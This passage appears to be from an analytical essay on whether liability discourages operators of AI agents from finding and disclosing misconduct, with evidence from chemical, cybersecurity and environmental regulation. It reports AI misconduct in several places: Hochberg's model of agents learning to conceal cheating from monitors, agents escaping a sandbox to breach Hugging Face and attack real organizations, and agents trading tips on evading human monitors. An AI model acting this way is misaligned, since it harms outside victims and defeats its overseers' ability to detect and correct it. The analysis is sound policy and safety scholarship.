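How much misconduct an operator can prevent by changing models depends on how much comes from the model and how much from the situation. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, ran 44 versions of six model families through the same impossible programming tasks, for a total of 2,640 runs. The version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure on the agent together explained 5%. Every copy of a version has the same tendencies, so a fault can recur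 across many tasks, and an update can change every copy at once. In several families a new version cheated far less than its predecessor, but one family cheated at high rates in every version. An operator can therefore remove a lot of misconduct by changing models, but it has to check the new model too.

The operator can't always correct the fault. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. The wholesaler can rewrite its agent's instructions, block unsupported price claims or switch to another supplier, but it usually can't retrain the model. If the fault is in the model, other companies' agents probably have it too. Those companies would all benefit from hearing about it, but only the wholesaler would pay the forfeit for revealing it.

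A fault shared by all copies of an agent also makes disclosure more expensive for an operator than for an employer. If one copy invents a competitor's price, everyone who has dealt with any copy has a reason to check, whereas customers of other brokers learn little about their own accounts when one broker turns out to be a fraud. Suppose the wholesaler uses the same agent on five marketplaces and has deposited €50,000 with each. Admitting to a false quote on one could put €250,000 at risk. Each supplier would still have to prove its own case, but would know what to ask for.

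An operator takes the greatest risk when it discloses a problem it cannot yet fix. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, raises the question of what would protect a developer from legal or reputational consequences if it disclosed a risk before mitigating it.

### Logs that already exist

The brokerage had to decide whether to tape its calls. AI agents often record their messages and actions as they work, so their operators mostly have to decide whether to read the logs and how long to keep them. This weakens Arlen's argument in one respect. The liability enhancement effect depends on how much more likely a sanction becomes when the firm looks for misconduct. If an arbitrator can demand the wholesaler's logs anyway, the logs can prove the lie whether or not anyone has read them.

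Reading the logs can still create new evidence against the operator. Whoever reads them may write a report that lists the false quotes by date and supplier, and a claimant who obtains the report has little left to prove. The readers also become potential witnesses. Trout and colleagues say that companies trying to limit their liability sometimes bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They see signs of this in insurance against cyberattacks and expect the same with AI. They would like governments to adjust the rules of discovery, which determine what evidence each side of a lawsuit must hand over. Under a fixed forfeit, the operator would worry about evidence of the wrong itself rather than of carelessness, but it would have just as much reason to bury the report.

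Deleting the logs might seem safer to an operator than leaving them unread, and Yao observes that the operator controls them. Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme removes this temptation by making an operator pay when its log is missing. In a marketplace without such a rule, the wholesaler could delete its logs after a day.

Operators can also have legitimate reasons for keeping incomplete records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that operators may be unable to monitor some of the information that users give an agent. Existing memory systems may not allow investigators to trace an incident, especially when several agents work together. Logging people's data also raises privacy concerns. An outsider would struggle to distinguish an operator with these difficulties from one that wanted less evidence.

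The law does limit deliberate ignorance. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats a party as knowing about wrongdoing if the wrongdoing was highly probable and the party deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine doesn't affect a forfeit that doesn't require knowledge, although it could increase an operator's liability beyond the stake. It also applies only when wrongdoing is highly probable, and a wholesaler that has never had a complaint may have no particular reason to suspect its agent.

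Complaints about an AI agent's misconduct may be rare because the businesses that deal with the agent don't look for it either. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that many such businesses will choose "comfortable ignorance" unless the law requires them to make inquiries, since checking costs money and delays transactions. Outsiders could then remain very unlikely to catch misconduct, and their chance of catching it largely determines whether an operator should look for it.

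### A fault that recurs for a year

The numbers in this example are invented. A fault makes an agent commit 10 wrongs a month, and the fault will last for a year unless the operator finds it. Outsiders catch 2% of the wrongs. The operator can find the fault by reading its logs and fix it at the end of the first month. Reading the logs costs nothing, and the operator gains nothing from the wrongs. It must refill its deposit after each forfeit, so every established wrong costs it the same amount.

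Suppose an operator that never looks for faults commits 120 wrongs, each with a 2% chance of a sanction. It expects to pay 120 × 0.02 = 2.4 forfeits. If it looks and fixes the fault, it commits only 10 wrongs, but if its records then expose half of those, it pays 5 forfeits. Fixing the fault saves 2.2 forfeits by preventing 110 wrongs, but the records add 4.8 by raising the chance of a sanction for the other 10 from 2% to 50%. The operator therefore pays less by not looking, even though looking would have prevented more than nine-tenths of the harm.

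If nobody outside the company sees the records, the operator can fix the fault without telling anyone. Outsiders still have a 2% chance of catching each of the first 10 wrongs, so the operator expects to pay only 0.2 forfeits for them.

| What the operator does | Expected forfeits if outsiders catch 2% | Expected forfeits if outsiders catch 5% | Chance of losing a single stake if outsiders catch 2% |
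|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 2.4 | 6 | 91% |
| Fixes the fault, and records expose half of the wrongs | 5 | 5 | 99.9% |
| Fixes the fault silently | 0.2 | 0.5 | 18% |

If outsiders detect 5% of wrongs, never looking costs the operator 6 forfeits, and looking costs less even if others can obtain its records. The two options cost the same when outsiders detect just over 4%. In general, looking costs less if the share of wrongs that outsiders detect, multiplied by the number of months the fault would last, exceeds the share that the operator's records would expose. Faults that would last for years are therefore worth finding even when outsiders detect very few of the wrongs.

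The last column of the table shows an arrangement in which the operator loses its whole stake at the first finding and can lose nothing more. Looking raises the chance of loss from 91% to 99.9%. Even at a detection rate of 5%, an operator that never looks would lose its stake 99.8% of the time, so it would still gain nothing by looking. This is a new form of Hamdani and Klement's problem, because preventing 110 wrongs does little for an operator that is almost certain to lose its whole stake over one of the remaining 10. These percentages assume that each wrong comes to light independently. If the records instead had an even chance of exposing all 10 wrongs or none, the operator would still expect 5 forfeits, but its chance of losing a single stake would be only 50%, which would give it good reason to look.

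So far, an operator that never looks has kept ignoring the fault even after paying for it. A more sensible operator would fix the fault after the first established complaint. At a detection rate of 2%, it would expect to pay about 0.9 forfeits over the year, which makes ignorance even more attractive. But if the complaint led an arbitrator to the old logs and half of the earlier wrongs came to light, waiting would cost about 18 forfeits on average, far more than the 5 for looking in the first month. Keeping logs therefore discourages ignorance only if someone is likely to read them eventually.

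None of this gives an operator much reason to fix a fault that makes money. Each false quote saves the wholesaler €8,000. If outsiders detect 2% of the false quotes, a forfeit of €20,000 costs the wholesaler only €400 per false quote on average. It would lose money only if they caught more than 40%. At a 2% detection rate, it would therefore prefer to leave the fault alone, whatever happened to its records. The silent fix is more plausible for wrongs that bring the operator no gain, such as deleting a customer's files.

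For wrongs of that kind, records that others can obtain tend to discourage the operator from looking, while secret records encourage it to look, fix the fault and say nothing. In the example, secrecy reduces the number of wrongs from 120 to 10. But most victims of those 10 would get no compensation, and other companies using the same model would learn nothing from the discovery. The operator would also pay for so few of its wrongs that it would have little reason to prevent the next fault.

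### When a fix only hides the fault

The silent fix is worth having only if it works, and Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, gives reasons to doubt that a common kind does. A developer that catches a model cheating can retrain it, penalizing each instance that a monitor detects. This may teach the model to stop cheating, or to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hochberg compares this to natural selection among tumour cells, where the immune system can destroy the cells it recognizes and leave the rest.

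In his mathematical model, an AI agent practises on a series of tasks, some of which have no honest solution. On each task it can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report that it can't solve the task. Completing a task earns a reward of 1, and so does cheating unless the developer withholds the reward. Cheating reduces the agent's net reward by a small amount *k*, and concealment reduces it by a further *c*. The monitor detects open cheating with probability *dₒ* and concealed cheating with a lower probability *dₖ*. During training, the agent gradually shifts towards the option with the highest net reward.

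If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, open cheating pays 1 − *dₒ* − *k* on average and concealed cheating pays 1 − *dₖ* − *c* − *k*. Concealment is therefore the better way to cheat whenever

*dₒ* − *dₖ* > *c*.

On a task without an honest solution, honest work earns nothing. When concealment is the better way to cheat, the penalty ends cheating on such tasks only if concealed cheating also earns less than nothing, which requires

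*dₖ* > 1 − *c* − *k*.

Hochberg's example shows how demanding this is. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, *k* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.02. The payoff is then 0.09 for open cheating and 0.87 for concealed cheating, and the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating to deter it. The penalty does deter cheating on tasks that the agent knows it can solve, because honest work on them has a payoff of 0.95. When the agent is unsure, it prefers concealed cheating if it sees more than about an 8% chance that the task is impossible.

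The developer could easily mistake this for success. In the example, the share of attempts that the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, even though the agent ends up cheating covertly on all of the impossible tasks, which make up 30% of the total. A second monitor that the developer hasn't used in training catches 60% of the concealed cheating, so it still flags 18% of attempts.

Hochberg also considers a fine on top of the lost reward. A larger fine makes concealed cheating even more attractive compared with open cheating. A large enough fine can still deter both, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. In the example, the fine would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward, or 17.4 times if the monitor flagged 5% of honest attempts.

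Two other responses work better in the model. The developer can remove the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing the tests that the agent was exploiting, so the agent gains nothing by hiding. It can also reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, while checking some of the reports to deter false ones. On tasks that the agent knows to be impossible, this reward must exceed the 0.87 that it gets from concealed cheating. The timing also matters. Hochberg simulated a single neural network learning all the tasks together. When the reward for honest reports began at the same time as the penalty, the network was still cheating covertly at the end of half of 100 runs. When the reward began before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting.

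These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that detection probabilities never change and that the training objective includes the costs of cheating and concealment. Hochberg chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the conditions hold for real language models.

He reanalysed 266 published training runs in which other researchers had penalized coding models according to a deception detector. In 119 runs, the final model had a low deception score, but 75 of those models still passed the test they could see much more often than the full set of tests. A low score was therefore poor evidence of good behaviour. But the runs don't show that penalties made the models' behaviour worse. The largest gaps between visible and full tests appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in only 13 of 90 runs with the heaviest one.

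Hochberg's penalty falls on the AI model during training, while a forfeit falls on the operator. His analysis includes no operator deciding whether to look, so it can't confirm Arlen's claim that liability discourages looking. It does qualify the evidence that agents ignore the threat of being caught. Telling an agent about an auditor may do little, but a penalty in training can change what the agent does, and an agent that has learned from penalties may hide its misconduct much as an employee would. No fine, however large, can make monitoring worthwhile in Arlen and Kraakman's five-wrongs example, whereas a very large penalty would end the cheating in Hochberg's example.

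The two problems can reinforce each other. An operator that pays only for established wrongs saves money whether its agent behaves better or becomes harder to catch. Suppose the operator in the recurring-fault example retrains its agent after the first month, and the agent still commits 10 wrongs a month but outsiders detect only 0.2% of them instead of 2%. The operator would expect to pay about 0.4 forfeits over the year, compared with 0.2 if it had genuinely repaired the fault and 2.4 if it had done nothing. The false repair therefore gives the operator most of the savings of a genuine one, while victims still suffer all 120 wrongs.

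The wholesaler, which doesn't train its own model, faces a milder version of this problem. Hochberg notes that a filter on an agent's messages doesn't by itself teach the model to hide anything. But he regards choosing between versions of a model as a form of selection too. A wholesaler that tried several models and kept the one with the fewest flagged messages might end up with the one whose lies were hardest to spot.

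Hochberg distinguishes a real repair from a hidden fault by comparing the training monitor with an independent one. For an operator with a stake, using the independent monitor has the same drawback as reading the logs in the first place, because anything found could make the operator forfeit the stake. Hochberg concludes that developers shouldn't be left to judge their own repairs and should report incidents, their fixes and the results of independent checks to an outside body.

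## Evidence from companies liable for employees, pollution and products

The argument that operators will avoid finding misconduct has so far rested mostly on arithmetic. Companies that make chemicals, run factories or store customers' data have faced similar choices for decades, and researchers have studied what they do. The main studies all leave room for explanations other than liability, because none comes close to an ideal experiment. In that experiment, courts could use what half of the companies discovered about themselves but not what the other half discovered, and researchers would compare how hard each half looked for problems.

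The studies also tend not to distinguish between three possible effects of liability, which are that companies look for problems less, record less of what they find, or report less of it. The evidence is strongest that they record less, because the people who discourage written records explain why they do so. The evidence that they report less is weaker, and the evidence that they look less is weakest, although Arlen's argument depends most on that effect.

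### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that US law makes it risky for a chemical company to study its own products. People who blame a product for a slow-developing disease such as cancer need research showing that the product can cause it before they can sue. The manufacturer is better placed to do that research than they are, but if it does none, it can usually avoid liability, because neither victims nor the government are likely to do it instead. If the manufacturer tests the product and finds a danger, it may have produced the best evidence against itself, and courts don't reliably protect manufacturers that tested thoroughly.

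This is an extreme case of the problem that Arlen described. Without testing, the chance of a sanction, *p₀*, is close to zero, so each illness that testing prevents would have cost the manufacturer almost nothing. The deterrent effect nearly disappears, while the liability enhancement effect can be very large.

The problem can also arise under negligence. Wagner cites the economist Steven Shavell, who analysed a rule under which courts judge a company by the risks it actually knew about. Under such a rule, learning about a risk can leave the company worse off, however little it costs to test for it.

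Wagner's main evidence is a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council estimated how many chemicals had no toxicity information.

| Group of chemicals | Estimated number | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 1,815 | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 3,350 | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% |
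| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds made per year | 12,860 | 78% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds | 13,911 | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 21,752 | 82% |

The last three groups contain about 48,500 largely unregulated chemicals, and roughly 80% of them had no toxicity information. The council also found no relation between how much manufacturers had tested a chemical and whether the council thought it deserved extra concern.

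Wagner concludes that manufacturers rationally choose ignorance. The figures in the table fit that conclusion, but they mainly compare chemicals that companies generally had to test before sale, such as drugs and pesticides, with chemicals that they could sell untested. Victims can sue the makers of both, so the figures are good evidence that a duty to test leads to more testing, but we can't use them to estimate how much more testing manufacturers would do if nobody could use the results against them.

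Cost alone might explain many of the gaps. In 1982, testing one chemical for cancer and birth defects cost between $300,000 and $700,000, and by 1996 a cancer test alone cost $2 million to $4 million. A manufacturer that pays for a test also helps competitors that sell the same chemical, because they can rely on the result for free.

Another weakness of the survey is that it measured only the information that was available. Wagner acknowledges that some manufacturers may have tested their products and withheld the results, so some of the missing information may reflect a failure to report tests rather than a failure to run them.

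It is hard to tell from outside whether a company avoids testing because it fears liability or because the tests are expensive. In 1981, the chief executive of the chemical company Monsanto said that it took the lead in testing and that regulators had no bearing on its need to test. Monsanto later objected when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required two screening tests on several chemicals, which the agency expected to cost between $200,000 and $328,000 per chemical. Wagner suspects that the company had not been doing even these basic tests. But Monsanto complained about the expense, which could explain its objection even if it didn't fear lawsuits.

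Wagner also collected patents, safety studies and lawsuits concerning 43 chemicals, and found that some had no satisfactory research on harm to reproduction. The chemicals came from a list that Wagner chose for its lack of safety information, so they can illustrate gaps in that information but not show how common those gaps are.

Companies do look for some kinds of wrongdoing, as the multinationals in Soltes's study did, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with Wagner's account. Looking for a problem is more worthwhile when outsiders might find it anyway, as in the example of the fault that recurs for a year. A whistleblower or competitor might expose an employee's bribe within months, whereas a cancer may take decades to appear and have several possible causes.

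Ramakrishnan predicts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability will discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society depends heavily on them to discover those risks. The prediction rests on legal reasoning, and the history of chemical testing supports it only modestly.

### Breach investigations without a report

When hackers break into a company's network, the company usually wants to know how they got in, but a written account of its mistakes would help customers sue over their stolen data. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how companies handle this conflict. Between 2020 and 2022, they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches.

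US companies often have an outside lawyer hire investigators. Attorney-client privilege can then keep communications with the investigators confidential, and a related rule protects documents they prepare in anticipation of a lawsuit. The security company CrowdStrike said outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

Privilege sometimes fails to keep documents confidential, so many lawyers prefer to have nothing in writing. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases.

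When lawyers do allow a report, they edit it heavily. One lawyer tells investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they didn't want the report to describe a server as vulnerable. Lawyers also keep recommendations out of reports. If investigators recommend nine improvements, the client makes only three, and an attacker later exploits one of the other six, the list would help prove that the client had ignored a warning.

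These interviews are the most direct evidence that liability affects what companies record. The lawyers gave lawsuits as their reason, and several said they changed their practice when the law changed. A 2020 court decision about a breach at Capital One, and a later one about a breach at Rutter's, made lawyers doubt that they could keep investigators' reports confidential. One lawyer said that about 75% of investigations produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and at most 25% did afterwards. Customers and journalists presumably cared about breaches as much as before, so fear of publicity alone can't easily explain the change. However, these figures are one lawyer's recollection, not a count of reports.

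Liability also seems to affect which incidents get a written report. Some lawyers were more willing to request a report when the company's security had been good, and several avoided one when the company had been negligent or expected a lawsuit. One lawyer would order a full report and use it to learn from the incident if the hackers had taken no personal information whose theft the company had to disclose. The worst failures therefore tend to be the least documented, so anyone who studied only the reports that were written would get too favourable a picture of corporate security.

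In all of these cases, the company still investigated, but liability had discouraged it from keeping a record. A missing record can make the next breach more likely. Lawyers often restrict direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff and limit who may learn the conclusions, so the people who maintain the network may never hear what went wrong. Lawyers also often refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators and the police. Nearly everyone interviewed accepted that a company without a report might struggle to reconstruct the incident later.

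Schwarcz and colleagues warn that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Their sample also leaned towards lawyers who work closely with insurers, and it included no companies' general counsels. Lawyers who specialized in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to refuse a written report. Some interviewees suggested that specialist firms exaggerate the importance of confidentiality because it keeps them in charge of the response. If so, companies may be keeping fewer records than even their interest in avoiding lawsuits would justify.

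The wholesaler could copy this approach by asking someone to read its agent's logs and report by telephone. An arbitrator could still demand the logs, but there would be no list of false quotes for a claimant to obtain. The approach works less well for a complicated fault, because an engineer may need exact examples to repair the agent, and a successor who never heard the call might later undo the repair.

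Lawsuits can also add to the record. Trout and colleagues point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and turned them into recommendations for safer practice. They credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply and make insurance more widely available. Those data existed because patients had made claims, so in this case liability helped doctors learn from errors. But claims can reveal only errors that somebody noticed and pursued, so the project's data can't show whether fear of malpractice suits led doctors to conceal others.

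### What companies disclosed to the EPA

Since 1995, the EPA's audit policy has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations of environmental law. According to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to install the required pollution controls or had shipped hazardous waste to unauthorized sites. Others had failed to file a form or label a container.

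Companies seem to have used the policy to report minor violations more often than serious ones. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compares all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it but whose violations came to light in the same period. Companies were more likely to use the policy to report violations such as missing paperwork than more serious violations of emission limits or permits. Large companies were also more likely to use it than small ones. Toffel and Short mention a 2004 study of cases filed under the policy, in which Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico suggested that companies don't report significant violations because the policy offers them a bad deal.

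Companies may be disclosing missing forms and concealing leaks, but the disclosures alone cannot establish that. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, so the worst ones could not appear among the disclosures. An internal audit may also find a missing form more easily than an intermittent leak. To show concealment, researchers would need to know what the companies had found and not disclosed. The internal records that Soltes studied come closer to providing that information, and they suggest that companies find far more misconduct than becomes public.

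The disclosures also don't show what companies would do under a fixed penalty, because the policy offered them a lower one. If companies disclosed mainly minor violations even with the lower penalty, they would presumably have disclosed even fewer serious ones under a fixed penalty, but nobody observed the same companies under both rules.

There is better evidence on what prompts companies to report. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions: Self-Policing in the Shadow of the Regulator*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or prosecution, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer attention. The theory predicts this, because a company benefits from silence only while *g*, the chance that outsiders will find the violation on their own, is low, and a recent inspection suggests that it isn't. But inspectors may also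 visit the facilities with the most violations, which have more to disclose.

The comparison of 551 disclosers with 551 other violators found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, possibly because of the choice of comparison group. Authorities had already caught every company in that group, presumably often through an inspection, so its inspection rate would have been unusually high. That could hide any tendency for inspections to encourage disclosure. Toffel and Short also describe a 2005 study by Paul Stretesky and Jackie Gabriel that likewise compared disclosers with caught violators, but found more disclosure in industries and regions with many inspections. On balance, the evidence suggests that companies report more when they expect someone else to find the violation, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

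### Whether companies that report behave better

A company that discloses a violation may have started to police itself seriously, or it may only want to look cooperative. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tried to tell these apart among facilities subject to the US Clean Air Act. They matched each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed.

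Toffel and Short then counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for instance from a ruptured tank, at the facilities that had to report them. After disclosure, the expected number fell by 20% compared with the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer releases a year from an earlier average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected the disclosing facilities 17% less often.

Facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in recent years accounted for most of the improvement. Their releases fell by 23%, compared with 7% for facilities with worse records, and the 7% drop could easily be due to chance. Inspections also fell by 23% at the facilities with clean records, with no detectable reduction at the others. The evidence that releases fell more at the clean facilities is only suggestive, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

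The main difficulty is that facilities chose whether to disclose. A new manager who took pollution seriously might have disclosed old violations and replaced old tanks in the same year, and the new tanks would have reduced releases with or without the disclosure. Toffel and Short found no difference in trends between the two groups in the two years before disclosure, which makes it less likely that an improvement was already under way but can't rule out a change that began at the same time as disclosure. The facilities also reported their own releases, so an apparent improvement could partly reflect changes in what they reported.

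In the 2007 version of the study, Toffel and Short used inspectors' findings instead. Across all facilities, the odds that an inspection found no violation rose by 70% after disclosure, and in the matched sample they more than doubled. But 85% of inspections had found no violation anyway, so raising the odds by 70% would bring that figure to about 91%. Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may also have become more lenient towards companies they regarded as cooperative. The finished article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reports improvements in both compliance and environmental performance.

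These results suggest that a regulator can offset some of the liability enhancement effect by how it treats companies afterwards. Suppose that each accidental release counted as one wrong and that the chance of a fine was proportional to the number of inspections. With 20% fewer wrongs, each 17% less likely to lead to a fine, a facility's expected fines would fall by about a third. Without the change in inspections, the 20% reduction in wrongs would lower expected fines only if self-policing raised the chance of a fine for each remaining wrong by less than a quarter. A marketplace that simply takes €20,000 for every proven lie does nothing to make such a fall in expected fines more likely.

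### Reasons to keep quiet without liability

Companies would avoid or conceal some findings even if nobody could sue or fine them. Wagner points out that discovering a hazard makes a manufacturer's product harder to sell, while customers go on assuming untested products are safe. Managers may also expect to have been promoted or changed jobs by the time a slow-developing disease appears. George Eads and Peter Reuter's study of nine companies, which Wagner cites, found that design work was so divided that executives could wrongly assume someone else had tested for safety. In a later article, Wagner (2004) adds that evidence of harm can lead to more regulation, which gives a company reason to stay silent even when it expects no lawsuit.

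Liability probably adds to these motives. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) describes how corporations have controlled research into the hazards of their products, which deprives plaintiffs of the evidence they need to sue. But none of this evidence shows how many of the missing tests are due to fear of lawsuits rather than fear of losing customers or reluctance to spend money.

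In cybersecurity, too, it is hard to separate the wish to avoid lawsuits from the wish to avoid publicity. State laws require companies to announce certain breaches but require only limited detail, so a company that keeps the rest out of court may also keep it out of the news. Schwarcz and colleagues note that the emphasis on confidentiality began with thefts of personal data, where legal costs were high, and later spread to ransomware attacks, where lawsuits were less common. Some of today's secrecy may therefore be habit. The shift away from written reports after the Capital One decision is still the best sign that legal risk has its own effect. Concern about publicity may have contributed to that shift, since a report that a plaintiff obtains can also reach the press.

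Publicity can work much like a larger fine. Suppose that each sanction in Arlen and Kraakman's five-wrongs example costs the firm €30,000 in lost business as well as a €20,000 fine. Monitoring raises the expected number of sanctions from 1 to 1.5, which adds €25,000 to the firm's expected losses, €10,000 of it in fines. If the authorities abolished the fine but still published their findings, monitoring would still cost the firm an expected €15,000 in lost business, plus whatever it spent on the monitoring itself.

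Publicity can also encourage a firm to monitor. In the milder version of the example, monitoring reduces the expected number of sanctions from 1 to two-thirds, so with the same loss of business per sanction, it would save the wholesaler another €10,000 on average. Fear of its suppliers' reaction could therefore lead the wholesaler to read its logs or to leave them unread, depending on whether monitoring lowers or raises the expected number of sanctions.

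## What AI companies found and disclosed in 2026

In 2026, some direct evidence appeared of how operators of AI agents behave, which studies of older industries can only suggest. Several AI companies learned that their own agents had entered or misused other people's computer systems. Most of these incidents happened while OpenAI or Anthropic was testing what its models could do, often without the usual safeguards. Each company operated its own agents and held most of the logs.

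### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, some agents got out through a service for downloading software. They then looked for the test answers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly with passwords and access tokens they had found online, and copied four private code repositories.

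Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network led its staff to investigate the agents. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face told them that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

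OpenAI disclosed the breach within about a day of making the connection, but it had seen warning signs for weeks. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the same kind of test, which they allowed to continue. On July 5, another alert showed that agents had taken control of the download service. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, reported the flaw to the software's developer and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

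OpenAI differs somewhat from the firm in Arlen's argument, which saves money by not looking for misconduct. It had working alarms and people who followed them up, but its incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. A forfeit for each break-in might have made the June decision more cautious, because stopping a test would have cost much less than the forfeit. It might also have made the team that saw the first signs in May more reluctant to write them down.

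OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and experts to assist them, including CrowdStrike. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that breached companies use this arrangement to keep investigators' findings confidential. OpenAI nevertheless published a long report on August 26, the same day two independent research firms published theirs, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI restricted the outside review to roughly the week of the breach and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices.

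### What Anthropic found when it searched

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude's task each time was to break into a simulated system. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open, and Claude attacked real organizations. In one test, a real company's web address matched the name of the fictional target. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour.

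Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. It had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The chance of discovery by outsiders, *g*, therefore seems to have been low. If *g* was one in twenty for each victim, then under a forfeit of €20,000 per victim, reporting all three incidents would have cost Anthropic €60,000, while silence would have cost it €3,000 on average.

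The search missed a fourth break-in. In its September 9 assessment, Anthropic says it had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agents overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They included the fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

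Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly, and it regretted relying so heavily on what they said they believed. The September account adds that one model had deleted a victim's records. Anthropic says its first analysis was weak because it wanted to disclose quickly. This is plausible, since it published within a week of finding the incidents and then corrected itself in public. But anyone who judged the misconduct from the July account alone would have judged it too leniently.

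The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported similar behaviour on August 4 from its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Digital Trends gives a total of 19 unauthorized actions in 122 runs of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the worst case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so these rates can't be compared with Anthropic's. The institute was also the operator in these tests, but it had no product to protect.

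### The wiki incident

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to Nolan, the agents had spent about two months exchanging tips on how to cheat in their tests and hide from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators started deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

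OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on September 5, after a news report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees but didn't say when it had learned of the activity. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. A few days later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that the activity had extended well beyond the wiki.

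OpenAI argued in its defence that the incident resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define one. OpenAI promised a framework, and later that month it disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

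If the employees and researchers are right, OpenAI fixed the fault and told nobody, like the operator in the example of the fault that recurs for a year. But fear of liability may not have been the reason. OpenAI was releasing a new model, Astra, which its own researchers had warned was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so avoiding bad publicity would have been reason enough. OpenAI also had little reason to expect the matter to stay secret, since the wiki's edit history was public and many of the accounts carried the company's name.

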